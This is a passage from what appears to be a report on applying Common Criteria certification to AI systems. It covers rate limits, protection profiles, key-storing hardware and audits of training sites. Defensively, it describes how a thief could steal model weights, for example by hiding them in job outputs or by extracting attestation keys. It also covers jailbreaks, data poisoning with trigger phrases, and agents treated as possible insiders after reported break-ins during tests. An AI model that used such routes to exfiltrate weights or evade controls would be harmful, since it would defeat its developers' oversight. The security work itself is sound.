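ETSI also requires developers who offer an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, to apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. It gives rate limits as an example but sets no figure, so a developer could comply with a limit so high that no customer ever reaches it.

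Suppose the threat is that a competitor collects the model's answers to train an imitation, and the objective is to slow bulk collection by any one customer. The functional requirement needs a numerical limit. If a useful imitation takes an estimated billion tokens of answers, and collection should take at least 100 days, the limit is 10 million tokens a day. (Both the estimate and the 100 days are invented.) The service must then deliver no more than that to any one customer, across all of that customer's accounts and access keys.

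To test the limit, the evaluator opens several accounts for one customer and requests answers from all of them at once, through every interface the service offers. The evaluator continues past midnight and through a restart, in case either resets the counter early, then adds up the tokens received. The test gives a clear pass or fail, but it doesn't show whether the limit is a good one. Ten customers working together could still collect a billion tokens in ten days, and some honest businesses may need more than 10 million a day. The profile could let developers set a lower limit, or a higher one for customers whose identity they have checked.

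A third provision is harder to convert. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand" adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which includes every jailbreak. Every system in which AISI found a universal jailbreak would therefore fail under a strict reading, while any developer who had tried to design for robustness would pass under a loose one.

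The authors would need to split ETSI's provision into separate requirements. For system failure, the threat is that the input classifier crashes and harmful requests reach the model unchecked. The objective is to stop serving requests when a safeguard is unavailable, so the functional requirement is that the service rejects every request the classifier has not approved. The evaluator shuts down the classifier while requests are arriving and checks that none reaches the model. For adversarial attacks, the authors would need to set an error rate, a minimum attacker effort or a response deadline, as in the specimen safeguard requirements. ETSI's provision contains no guidance on choosing these figures.

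ETSI TS 104 008, a specification for assessing AI systems continuously, also sets out a general method for making such choices. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026), an organisation collects the requirements that apply to its system and sorts them into areas such as accuracy and cybersecurity. It then identifies the risks in each area and derives metrics and thresholds that software can check. This resembles the conversion above, but each organisation does it for its own system. Two developers could therefore derive different thresholds from the same provision, whereas a profile would set the same thresholds for both.

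### The profile on the programme in Rome

A group in the Common Criteria community has already developed a protection profile for AI systems. Its talk, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026, abstract), was scheduled for 1 October at the conference in Rome. The profile is modular and "agnostic", meaning that it covers machine learning systems in general rather than one kind of model.

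The presenters describe current evaluations as focused on exploiting the model itself. They propose instead an ordinary vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, directed at AI-specific assets. They rely on prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, for the list of assets.

In the invented inference service, these assets would probably include the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and the data for training the next classifier. A tester who attacked only the model would send it thousands of requests and grade the answers. Under the proposed approach, the tester might use a stolen staff password to try to lower a classifier's threshold, or slip altered examples into the training data. Laboratories already have staff who can run such tests, and they can easily tell whether an attack succeeded by checking whether the threshold has changed. The same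 tests would work on a model of a completely different design.

The approach does not cover attackers who reach an asset through the model's ordinary answers, without breaking into anything. A customer may get the model to repeat its system prompt by asking in the right way. In a model inversion attack, which ETSI tells developers to include in their threat modelling, the attacker infers sensitive training data from the model's outputs. Jailbreaks are a larger omission, since they need not compromise any asset.

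The presenters say their approach can serve as a "solid" basis for certification, but the abstract reports no trial evaluation. The claim is plausible for the confidentiality and integrity of the weights. To evaluate safeguards, a laboratory would also have to attack the model.

### A base profile with modules

Common Criteria allows authors to write a base profile with the requirements that all products in a category share, and modules that add requirements for particular functions. The American scheme already does this for firewalls, using a module that extends a base profile for network devices. A vendor claims conformance to the base profile and the modules that fit its product.

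An AI profile could have the following parts.

| Part | Possible contents | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Staff login, audit log, signed updates, a manifest that identifies every component | High: close to existing profiles |
| Weights module | Encryption, key release, two-person approval, output limits | Fairly high: conventional tests apply |
| Safeguards module | Blocking when a classifier fails, error rates by category, resistance to adaptive attackers | Mixed: only the first has a settled test |
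| Agents module | A mediator for each tool, minimum permissions, no route around the mediator | Low: evaluation methods are still new |

The agents module would have the least to build on. NIST has proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents but has not drafted either. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, announced a work item on security evaluation methods for AI agents only in December 2025.

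The modules would also affect one another. A safeguards module might require the service to log blocked requests so that staff can study new attacks. The log would contain customers' private text, so the base profile would have to require that it be kept confidential as well as protected from alteration. Someone has to check each combination of modules for such effects.

Modules also make it easier to mislead buyers. The hypothetical developer could claim conformance only to the base profile and announce that its service conforms to "the AI profile", even though the laboratory had not tested the weight protection or the safeguards. The scheme could prevent this by requiring developers to state which modules, if any, a certificate covers whenever they mention it.

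Several bodies could maintain such a profile. ETSI's AI security committee already maintains the baseline and took about eight months to turn its specification into a European Standard. A national agency can act alone, as Germany's BSI did for fingerprint readers, but buyers in other countries may want different requirements. An international technical community would probably be the best choice. It could include laboratories and government buyers as well as developers, and members of the recognition arrangement would accept certificates under its profile up to level 4. Developers know the most about attacks on their systems, but they benefit from easy requirements, so they should not control the pass marks.

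The maintainers could have the profile itself evaluated, which the European certification rules allow (EUR-Lex, 2025). The evaluation can find gaps between the profile's threats and its requirements, but it can't show that the profile lists the right threats.

### Freezing practice too early

A shared profile could make today's methods compulsory before anyone knows whether they are good. Vendors were still claiming conformance to BSI's 2009 fingerprint profile in 2020. Safeguards for language models change much faster. AISI compared the biological safeguards of two systems, and a pass mark based on the first would have been far too low six months later.

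A profile could also require a defence that doesn't work. If one had required any of the five defences that made no clear difference in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, every developer would have paid to install it and every laboratory would have confirmed that it was installed. Under exact conformance, a developer with a better defence could not have had it evaluated in place of the required one.

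The shared vocabulary for such requirements is also unfinished. In February 2026, ISO/IEC began a project to extend Common Criteria and its evaluation methodology to AI functionality. A profile written now might need its own extended requirements, as MindSpore did, and might then have to be rewritten once the international ones are published.

The argument for going ahead anyway is that buyers can't compare claims without a common minimum. If every vendor based its pass marks on its own product, as Huawei did, a buyer would learn little about which product was better. Mueck argues similarly that ETSI's baseline frees users from having to trust "a vaguely documented proprietary solution", because they can be sure that the maker considered key design principles. Mueck chairs ETSI's board, so he has an interest in the standard's success. His argument is weak for provisions as open as "proportionate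 protections", but much stronger for a profile whose requirements a laboratory has tested.

Governments can also make a minimum compulsory. Since March 2026, Australia has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to meet rules based on an earlier ETSI baseline, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). If governments did the same with an AI profile, more developers would adopt it, but a mistake in it would be harder to correct.

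The risk of freezing bad practice varies by module. Encryption and two-person approval are old, well-understood measures, so the profile's writers could finish the base and the weights module now. They could publish the safeguards module as a trial that expires after a year unless they renew it. This module would state the results a safeguard must achieve and let the developer choose the defence. The laboratories would keep the list of attacks in a separate document that they could update at any time. If the trial module expired without a replacement, developers could still certify the protection of their weights, and buyers would not be relying on safeguard tests that attackers had already learned to beat.

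## Choosing and certifying hardware that holds the weights

Encryption protects a stolen checkpoint only if the thief cannot also get the key, so the weights module of an AI profile would depend on the hardware that stores the keys. Common Criteria's strongest precedent is in key-storing hardware, specifically the chips in payment cards and passports.

### Why smartcards suit the method

A smartcard chip is a complete small computer with a processor, memory and a few contacts or an antenna. The evaluation boundary can follow the edge of the chip and also include its manuals and any software the manufacturer supplies. *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, 2025), usually called PP-0084, sets out the shared requirements for such chips. It assumes that nobody controls the chip or its surroundings after it goes into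 use. A thief can work on the chip in a stolen passport at home for months, so the chip has to protect itself.

An attacker may work out a key from tiny variations in a chip's power consumption, touch its internal wires with fine probes, or disturb it with light or voltage spikes until it makes an error they can exploit. Attackers can also try to alter the circuits, abuse functions meant for factory testing, or predict the chip's random numbers.

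PP-0084 requires at least assurance level 4 with several additions, including AVA_VAN.5, the highest of the standard's five levels of vulnerability analysis. The evaluation also covers the chip's design and manufacture, up to delivery by the manufacturer. A certificate under PP-0084 would therefore give some support to the assumption, made for the invented weight store, that nobody had altered its chips in the factory.

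The first version of PP-0084 dates from 2014, and BSI certified the revision in February 2026. According to BSI (2026), the main changes are the move to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, a new package for memory access control, and a single package for cryptographic services in place of three. The industry association Eurosmart, in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), also describes a companion profile, PP-0125, which uses multi-assurance evaluation, with the closest checks on functions such as loading new software onto the chip.

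A profile can remain useful for twelve years between versions because the attacks are described in separate documents. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes known attacks and how to score their difficulty. It draws on a working group called JHAS, which includes certification bodies, laboratories, developers and users, according to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*. If someone finds a new way to read a key from a chip's radiation, the group can change what laboratories are expected to try without anyone rewriting the profile. Members need specialist equipment and considerable trust in one another, since they discuss attacks on products already in use.

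ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, and testing a product built on an already certified chip to take one to three.

### How an application reuses the chip's result

The second of those figures refers to composite evaluation. Suppose a company writes a payment application for a certified chip. The chip's laboratory passes on a report that may include rules for the software and additional tests for the combination. One rule might be to check each PIN comparison twice, in case an attacker disturbs the first. The laboratory evaluating the application checks that the software follows the rules and then attacks the finished product, but it does not re-evaluate the chip.

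The two laboratories may be competitors, so *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which established the EUCC scheme, requires the chip's laboratory to share the relevant information with the other one. One evaluation of a chip can then support products from many companies.

The chip's certificate does not make the application safe. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales acknowledge that a chip cannot stop malicious software running on it from compromising the data that software controls. A chip could meet every requirement in PP-0084 and still run a badly written payment application that prints the customer's key on a receipt.

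ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025) allows composite evaluation in principle for any secure IT product that contains an independently evaluated component, not just smartcards. The invented developer's key-release software, which runs on a certified key module, would therefore qualify.

### From the key module to accelerator memory

Smartcard chips are too small to hold the hypothetical developer's weights. The 2 TB checkpoint would fill a million chips with 2 MB of storage each. A chip would also be too slow to decrypt the weights, taking 23 days at 1 MB per second. But the key that decrypts the checkpoint is only 32 bytes long, and a small sealed device can protect it very well.

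The release of the weights could work as follows:

1. The store encrypts the new checkpoint with a random data key. The key module encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the module, and the store keeps the result next to the checkpoint.
2. An inference server starts up and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. Its processor includes the public key in the signed attestation report.
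3. If the report passes the module's checks, the module decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the server's public key, so that only this server can read it.
4. The server recovers the data key inside its trusted execution environment and decrypts the checkpoint piece by piece.
5. The server sends the weights over an encrypted link to its accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Each accelerator decrypts its share into its own memory.

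After the last step, the weights are readable, because an accelerator needs them in usable form for every token it generates. Nvidia's H100, for example, does not encrypt its main memory even in confidential mode. It blocks access from the rest of the server and relies on the memory being in the same sealed package as the processor.

If each accelerator has 192 GB of memory, one copy of the 2 TB model needs at least 11 accelerators. A service that runs 100 copies would have readable weights in at least 1,100 accelerators. The module cannot control these copies. If the developer finds that an intruder controls one of the servers, it can configure the module to refuse that server's next request, but the intruder may already have the data key and the weights.

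### How the devices compare

In the table, "key module" means a hardware security module, which is larger than a smartcard chip and usually sits in a server room. A secure element is a smartcard-type chip that can run several applications, like those in phones.

| | Smartcard chip or secure element | Key module | Confidential-computing processor | Accelerator with a confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
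| What it can hold | Keys and small programs | Many keys and the software that releases them | Hundreds of gigabytes in encrypted memory outside the chip | Roughly 100 to 300 GB, in memory inside the package |
| Physical attackers | Expected to have the chip in a laboratory | The casing resists or detects tampering, to a degree that depends on the model | Mostly excluded by the manufacturer | Partly excluded by the manufacturer |
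| What it can prove remotely | That it is a genuine chip, if it has this optional function | On some models, that a key was created inside the module | Which software the server started | Its firmware and whether confidential mode is on |
| Common Criteria in 2026 | Mature profiles and specialist laboratories | Established profiles and certified models | No counterpart to PP-0084 in general use | No counterpart to PP-0084 in general use |

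The devices on the left are still getting new protection profiles. Gil Bernabeu of the industry body GlobalPlatform reports in *Enabling Next-Generation Secure Elements Using New Protection Profiles* that the Spanish certification body approved GlobalPlatform's revised secure element profile in December 2025. Existing certificates also remain in use. For example, sec-certs lists a certificate, valid until February 2030, for an Infineon chip at assurance level 6 that conforms to the 2014 version of PP-0084.

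A manufacturer would have difficulty getting a comparable certificate for an accelerator under the European scheme. The European Commission's regulation allows certification at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 only if a product belongs to a recognised technical domain or a listed protection profile covers it. A domain is a family of similar products with common evaluation methods. The two domains are smartcards and hardware devices with security boxes, the second of which suits key modules, and an accelerator fits neither. The manufacturer could request an exception and propose its own methodology, but the regulation reserves this for exceptional and justified cases.

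This rule is justified because a top grade means little unless laboratories agree on which attacks to try. They have had decades to agree about smartcards, but for accelerators there is no public catalogue of attacks and no equivalent of JHAS.

A manufacturer could certify one corner of an accelerator sooner. Draft European standard iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) lists PP-0117 alongside PP-0084 among the profiles it covers. PP-0117 is for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. If an accelerator kept its signing keys in such a subsystem, a laboratory could test that part much as it tests a smartcard, and the developer would have better grounds for believing the accelerator's reports. The weights would still be in the ordinary memory beside it. The 2026 ICCC programme also has a talk on a protection profile for chiplet systems, in which several pieces of silicon share a package.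 Many large accelerators are built this way, so a profile of this kind might eventually cover more of the device.

### Flaws in certified chips

Even the devices in the left-hand columns have failed. The two best-known cases involve cryptographic software that Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, supplied with its hardware.

ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017, was a mistake in how the software generated RSA keys. An RSA key pair is secure because nobody can find the two large primes behind the public key. The software took a shortcut and produced only primes of the form

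p = *k*M + (65537^*a* mod M),

where M is a fixed product of many small primes. This left so few possibilities for *a* and *k* that for common key lengths an attacker could recover the primes. SecurityWeek explains that the attacker needed only the public key. Nobody had to steal the card, or even be in the same country.

The researchers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, dates the flaw in certified devices to at least 2012, so it went unnoticed for five years or more. According to Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions of Keys Vulnerable* (2017), the flaw affected 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) advised organisations to replace vulnerable keys and devices.

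Replacing the key would protect future checkpoints, but not one that had already been stolen. Suppose the hypothetical developer had encrypted its data key with a vulnerable RSA key, and a thief had copied the checkpoint together with the encrypted data key. The thief could take as long as needed to compute the RSA private key, then use it to decrypt the data key and, with that, the checkpoint.

EUCLEAK, from 2024, leaks secrets through the chip's electromagnetic radiation. It concerns ECDSA, a common method of signing data. For each signature the chip picks a new secret number *k* and computes

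*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *h* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key, *n* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* make up the signature. The time Infineon's software took to compute the inverse of *k* varied with the secret values involved. An attacker with a probe near the chip could measure this and work out *k*. The private key then follows from one line of algebra: *d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*.

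The attack needs physical access and expensive equipment, according to GCVE's vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024). The record lists older versions of the YubiKey 5, a login token, and of the YubiHSM 2, a small key module of the kind the invented developer might buy. The flaw could have exposed a key that the module used to sign messages, allowing a thief to impersonate the module, but it would not directly have exposed a master key used only for encryption. Infineon's TPMs, chips that many computers use to sign reports about their own software, had the same weakness.

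A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the vulnerable part of the software went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or 5.

The 80 evaluations were probably not 80 independent chances to find the flaw, because laboratories reuse earlier results, as composite evaluation encourages, and tend to try attacks they already know. Reuse saves a lot of work, but it can also carry one mistake into dozens of products. Still, EUCLEAK required the attacker to have the device and a well-equipped laboratory, which makes it far harder than copying a file. ROCA is more worrying for a developer because it made the physical protection irrelevant.

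These two cases give the developer a reason not to rely on one manufacturer, though they cannot show how often certified chips fail, which would take data on all certified products. The developer could split the data key into two random-looking halves and keep them in modules from different makers that do not share a cryptographic library. A thief would then need a flaw in each module. This would make every release of the key somewhat slower and add another device that can break down.

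### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from whoever runs the server, including a dishonest cloud provider. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that showed how much this protection depends on the person running the server not physically tampering with it.

All three used a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory modules. Each board cost roughly $1,000 or less to build. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but on these servers the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Somebody watching the connection can therefore recognise repeated values, and somebody who can interfere with it can put old data back without the processor detecting it. With these techniques, the researchers read or altered protected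 data on Intel and AMD servers. In some of the attacks, they also extracted the key the processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

A processor can protect against replayed data, but it has to keep and check extra information for every block of memory. This is practical for a few megabytes but much less so for the hundreds of gigabytes that an AI server uses, which is part of the reason these servers are weaker than a smartcard.

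Intel and AMD had already excluded such physical attacks from their threat models, and they did not treat the results as failures to deliver the promised security. In Common Criteria terms, they had assigned physical protection to the operational environment, which left customers to keep attackers with circuit boards away from the servers. This is a legitimate choice that a security target could state openly. It suits a company that owns its data centre better than one that rents servers, and it doesn't suit a company whose main worry is an employee with access to the server room.

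The stolen signing key is the most serious result for the invented developer. A thief could buy a processor of the right type, extract its key at home, and sign a report that lists the approved software. If the thief could also reach the key module over the network, the report would pass the module's checks of the signature, random number and hash. The module would then release the data key to the thief's machine, while still meeting its security target in full. The accelerators would not prevent this, because the thief would not need to use their confidential mode.

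The developer can partly block this route by listing the individual processors it has bought and installed. Attestation reports can identify the processor that signed them, so the module could reject reports from any processor not on the list. A key extracted from any other processor would then be useless, and the thief would have to open one of the developer's own servers, or one on its way to the data centre.

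### Which part of the precedent transfers

The smartcard method transfers almost unchanged to the key module and its key-release software, because laboratories already know how to do this work. It does not extend to the server, because the European definition of a composite product requires the underlying product to be certified already, so a laboratory cannot base a composite evaluation of the inference service on an uncertified accelerator. The laboratory could still evaluate the service, but it would have to assume that the processors and accelerators work as their manufacturers describe and accept the manufacturers' exclusions.

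It would be a mistake to wait for an accelerator with the physical resistance of a smartcard. A developer can guard its servers, whereas a passport issuer cannot guard every passport and so needs a chip that resists attack even after it is stolen. The developer could usefully borrow three other things from the smartcard industry: a shared protection profile, a group of laboratories and manufacturers that exchange attacks in confidence, and a catalogue of attacks that the group keeps current. Large buyers of accelerators can ask for all three, and the 2025 attacks would be the catalogue's first entries.

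Until then, a certificate for the key module should list, next to the claim, the processors the module trusts and the attacks their manufacturers exclude. In the case of the invented developer, a buyer would learn from the certificate that the master key is safe from a well-equipped laboratory, and that the weights are safe as long as nobody reaches any of the servers with a circuit board.

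## Checking the training environment and the handling of weights

A certified key module can't protect a checkpoint that somebody copied before the weight store encrypted it. The specimen security target for the store includes the assumption that nobody made such a copy. Evaluators can check such assumptions using Common Criteria's life-cycle requirements, which cover how and where a vendor makes a product. For smartcards, evaluators visit design offices and chip factories under these requirements.

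The boundary of the target of evaluation determines whether an evaluator would visit the hypothetical developer's training cluster. If the target is the weight store, the development environment is where engineers write the store's software. The checkpoint is data that the store protects, so the cluster is outside the evaluation. If the target is the inference service with the model inside it, training is part of production, so the cluster is a production site.

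### What evaluators inspect

The most detailed public guide to the chip maker's side is ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), the European rules for sites that make smartcards and similar devices. A second version, dated December 2025, now applies, according to the ENISA page that hosts the rules (*Minimum Site Security Requirements*, 2024). The amending regulation on EUR-Lex cites new technology and changing threats among the reasons for such updates. The 2023 text still gives a good picture of what auditors look for.

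ISO/IEC divide the life-cycle class into families of related requirements, most of them graded. Configuration management tracks which version of every part went into a product. At a chip maker, the evaluator might pick a finished chip and trace it back through the wafer and the masks to the design files. Under the 2023 rules, the factory's system must also ensure that only the planned recipes run, in the right order, and must record each step.

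The AI counterpart is a provenance check, in which the evaluator picks a deployed checkpoint and asks for the data, training code, settings and parent checkpoint that produced it. The provenance record needs a hash of each item, as in the manifest that identifies a version of the inference service. Recomputing the hash of the 2 TB checkpoint takes about 17 minutes at 2 GB per second.

ENISA also counts rejects and scrap as assets, and gives the example of a mill that cuts each edge of a discarded chip three times. In AI training, the scrap includes intermediate checkpoints. If the invented developer saves the model every six hours during a six-week run, it will have 168 checkpoints, or 336 TB. The last few dozen are nearly as valuable as the final one. The evaluator should be able to find each of them in storage or in a deletion record.

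Development security covers buildings, networks and staff. The lower of its two components requires the developer to identify its controls, and the higher also requires it to justify why they are sufficient. ENISA expects two layers of protection around a chip maker's development area, one to detect intruders and one to delay them until help arrives. The evaluator inspects both layers, then might check whether the badge and accounts of someone who left last month still work. At an AI developer, the most revealing check would probably be comparing the accounts that can read the weights with the people whose jobs require that access.

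Delivery covers how the product gets to the customer. A chip maker might send sealed boxes in a locked van with two people, and tell the recipient the seal numbers in an encrypted message. The invented developer's customers never receive the model, so strictly speaking there is nothing to deliver. The risky step is moving the weights from the weight store to cloud regions (a cloud company's separate groups of data centres). An evaluator would more naturally treat this as a transfer between production sites, which belongs to development security. ENISA requires encryption and a signature for confidential transfers, and a signature alone where only integrity matters.

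The tools and techniques family requires a vendor to use well-defined development tools. If a compiler could translate the same code differently each day, an evaluator could learn little about the product by reading its source code. For an AI developer, the tools include the training framework and the code that filters the data. The 2026 edition also has a family on development artefacts, whose highest component covers regenerating the product with such tools. A software vendor can recompile its program and compare the result with the original, but the invented developer would have to retrain its model on its cluster for another six weeks. The new weights would still differ slightly, because thousands of chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

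The developer could instead rerun the six hours of training between two saved checkpoints and check that the results match within a tolerance. The evaluator should choose the interval at random after training ends. But if the developer had falsified the record of only one interval, the evaluator would have a 1 in 168 chance of choosing it.

For life-cycle definition, a chip maker describes the stages its product goes through, such as design, mask production, wafer testing and assembly, and who controls each one. An AI developer's stages might be data collection, initial training, refusal training, testing, release and retirement. The evaluator checks that a sample of real releases went through the approvals in the description. The sample should include an urgent release, since staff are most likely to skip a stage when they are rushed.

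Flaw remediation, which Brown records as an addition to MindSpore's assurance level, covers how a developer responds to reported flaws. A chip maker has to work out which products a flaw affects and tell customers what to do. Suppose a researcher tells the invented developer that somebody planted harmful text in a batch of web pages. Before starting any patch procedure, the developer needs to know which checkpoints it trained on those pages, which later models it built from them, and which classifiers it trained on the answers of any of these models. An evaluator could test this by asking the same questions about a randomly chosen data file and timing the developer's reply.

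### One checkpoint from training to deployment

The invented developer could keep the following evidence as a checkpoint moves from one team or system to the next.

| Handover | Evidence the developer keeps | Evaluator's check |
|---|---|---|
| Data team to training cluster | A signed list of data files with their sources and hashes | Recompute a sample of hashes and look for files on the cluster that are not on the list |
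| Training team to testing team | A signed record linking the checkpoint's hash to its data list, code version, settings and parent | Repeat one interval of training and compare the result |
| Testing team to weight store | Test results that name the same hash, a release approval, the store's receipt, and deletion records for copies on the cluster | Compare the hashes and search the cluster and its backups for leftover copies |
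| Weight store to cloud region | Approvals from two custodians, a signature on the encrypted file, and a receipt from the region | Change one byte of a test checkpoint in transit and see whether the region rejects it |
| Cloud region to inference server | The server's attestation report and the log entry for the key's release | Compare the number of key releases with the number of servers that started |
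| Service to retirement | A record that the key module destroyed the key, and deletion records for every region | Ask the module for the key and try to start a server with the old checkpoint |

The training team's record links the checkpoint's hash to the signed data list, and every later record includes the same hash. The evaluator can therefore trace a running server back to the training data. If someone substitutes a different checkpoint along the way, the hashes will not match.

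Theft is much harder to detect, because copying the weights leaves the original and its hash unchanged. Evidence that no one has stolen the weights has to come from access logs, network limits and searches for leftover copies. This evidence is weaker, because a log can miss any route the developer forgot to monitor.

### Site certification and reuse

The general Common Criteria methodology specifies what to examine at a site but leaves evaluators to decide which security measures are acceptable. ENISA wrote its minimum requirements so that smartcard evaluators would apply the same standard. Each control has a mandatory objective and a set of expected measures. Developers may replace a measure if they provide clear evidence of the required level of security. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security management standard, is "neither necessary nor sufficient".

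A laboratory doesn't have to repeat the site visit for every product. It can write a Site Technical Audit Report, which gives other laboratories and certification bodies the information they need to reuse its findings. According to ENISA (2025), a site's controls often apply to other products from the same developer and to products from other developers, especially if they follow the same life-cycle processes.

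A company can also have a site certified separately from any product. The Dutch scheme certifies sites against a site security target, which states what the site claims. TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* argues that site certification will continue under the new European scheme. It says the practice spread across borders after national schemes agreed to accept one another's audit reports. TrustCB issues and sells the Dutch certificates, so it has an interest in their future, but ENISA did publish a final version of its own audit-report method in December 2025.

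Site certification would suit the invented developer because the same cluster produces a new model every eight weeks, and its procedures change much less often than the weights. If an audit stayed valid for two years, one visit could support 13 models. Each model would still need its own provenance records, and the developer would have to report major changes at the site. The developer could also have the cluster certified even if it submitted only the weight store for product evaluation. A buyer would then have independent evidence for one of the store's most important assumptions.

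MindSpore's evaluators reused three site audits, so the method has already worked for AI software. But those audits supported the evaluation of a software library, which is very different from checking how a company trains and guards a frontier model.

### Thousands of researchers

ENISA's 2023 rules suit a chip design team working in a few locked rooms. Sensitive information must stay on dedicated computers that nobody can reach from outside the development network. Staff may see only what they need for their work. For the most critical material, two authorised people should be present for all access and every action.

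Suppose the invented developer has 2,000 researchers who experiment on its current model. It can't have a second person watch each of them all day. But most of them need to run the model and see the results, which doesn't require reading the weight file. The developer could let them submit jobs that run where the weights are stored and return only a limited amount of output.

A dishonest researcher could write a job that hides pieces of the weights in its results. With a limit of 10 MB per job, copying 2 TB would take 200,000 jobs. One researcher running five jobs a day would need about 110 years, but an intruder who controlled all 2,000 accounts and ran jobs at the same rate on each could finish in 20 days. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 would cut both times to a quarter. A limit on each job therefore works against a lone insider but not against somebody who has taken over the login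 system, so the developer would also need to monitor the total output of all jobs.

To check the limit, the evaluator could log in as an ordinary researcher and try to extract a test model through job results. Some researchers need much larger outputs because they study a model's internal calculations. The developer could put them in a separate, smaller group, vet them more closely, and require a second person to approve each export. ENISA gives reference and criminal record checks as examples of vetting, and asks developers to consider collusion when they design controls. Neither precaution would reliably stop a trusted employee whom a foreign agency recruits years later.

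### Rented data centres

The 2023 rules don't allow systems with sensitive content to run in shared environments, which is a problem for a developer that rents its machines. The developer could reserve whole servers, but the cloud company would still control the building and much of the network. The cloud company's administrators would be insiders whom the developer had neither hired nor vetted. The evaluator would also need the company's permission to enter the building.

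Reusable audits could partly solve this problem. The cloud company could commission one audit of a data centre and give the report to the laboratory evaluating each AI developer that rents space there. Each laboratory would then only have to examine what its developer does differently, such as who holds the keys and which staff can start jobs.

They would also need a rule about which sites require a visit. For hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, evaluators visit the sites where the vendor designs the product, assembles it and loads the first keys, plus any others that a protection profile names. ENISA doesn't require visits to every factory that makes a transistor or memory chip. A similar rule for AI might include the training cluster, the weight store and the place where staff sign the final checkpoint. It could leave out the thousands of websites that supply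 training data, as long as the developer checks the data on arrival.

### Data that nobody can inspect

Those checks are difficult because of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. For instance, the model might behave normally until a request contains a certain phrase, then comply even if it was trained to refuse such requests. A chip maker that imports parts from an untrusted source should inspect them if a modification could compromise the product, but an AI developer collects far too much text to read.

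Suppose an attacker plants 250 pages in a collection of a billion. An evaluator who reads 10,000 pages at random has about a 0.25% chance of seeing at least one of them, and might not recognise it. The developer's provenance records would not help find the pages, because a hash identifies a poisoned file as accurately as a clean one. Testing the finished model could also miss the attack if the testers never tried the phrase that triggers it.

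An evaluator can still check who can add data, whether the developer records each source, and whether any single employee can change the final data list. These controls make it harder for an insider to poison the data, but they do much less against someone who publishes poisoned pages on the web for the developer to collect. A life-cycle certificate could therefore support a claim that the developer trained on the data it listed, but not that the data was harmless.

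### Agents inside the site

AI agents now write training code, start jobs and read logs at AI developers, often with their own credentials. The 2023 rules have no category for them. ENISA's definition of a team member covers employees, contractors, consultants, students and other outside users. Vetting, confidentiality agreements and disciplinary procedures make sense for these people but not for an agent. The rules also cover development tools, but they rely on controlling which version is in use, and the same version of an agent may act differently if it reads a different web page or file.

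In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The evaluator should therefore treat an agent as a possible insider, as the draft SL5 standard does with misaligned models. Some of ENISA's rules for human users work quite well for agents too. Each agent can have its own account and a named person responsible for it. It can work without administrator rights, and its logs can be stored where it can't alter them.

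ENISA wants a second person involved before anyone opens a data channel into or out of a secure network. If an agent requests the channel, approval from another copy of the same model adds little protection, because both copies may make the same mistake or follow the same planted instruction. The approver should be a human who didn't start the agent's task. Administrators' logs also need checking far more often than the monthly minimum in the 2023 rules, since an agent with access to the weight file could send it out within hours.

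The evaluator can test an agent's access without predicting what the agent will do. The evaluator uses the agent's account to try to read the weights, change the data list, approve a request and open an outside connection. If every attempt fails, an agent limited to that account couldn't have done these things by the same routes. The test doesn't cover subtler harm the agent could do within its permissions, such as adding a small error to the training code that a reviewer misses.

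### Proposals to modernise the rules

The certification community is already discussing changes to how it treats development sites. The 2026 ICCC programme includes a talk by Alireza Rohani, a certifier at TrustCB, on certifying modern development environments. Thomas Schroeder of Deutsche Telekom Security was due to speak about reusing life-cycle results and evaluating sites. Dan O'Loughlin of the chip company Qualcomm proposed changing Common Criteria so that cloud services and large language models can be used securely in high-assurance design environments.

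Qualcomm's interest shows that chip makers now want tools that AI developers already use. A language model that helps an engineer debug a circuit has to read part of the design. If the model runs in an outside company's cloud, that part leaves the dedicated network that the 2023 rules require. The chip maker could run a model on its own isolated servers instead, but that model might be less capable.

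ENISA's rule on replacing measures could allow cloud services without dropping the objectives. A chip maker or an AI developer could argue that reserved servers, encryption with its own keys and an audit of the cloud company protect its secrets as well as a private computer room would. This is plausible when the threat is thieves or dishonest employees, but less so when it is the cloud company's own administrators, who have physical access to the servers and could attach the kind of circuit board that defeated confidential computing in 2025.

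## Rating attacks on AI systems in the vulnerability analysis

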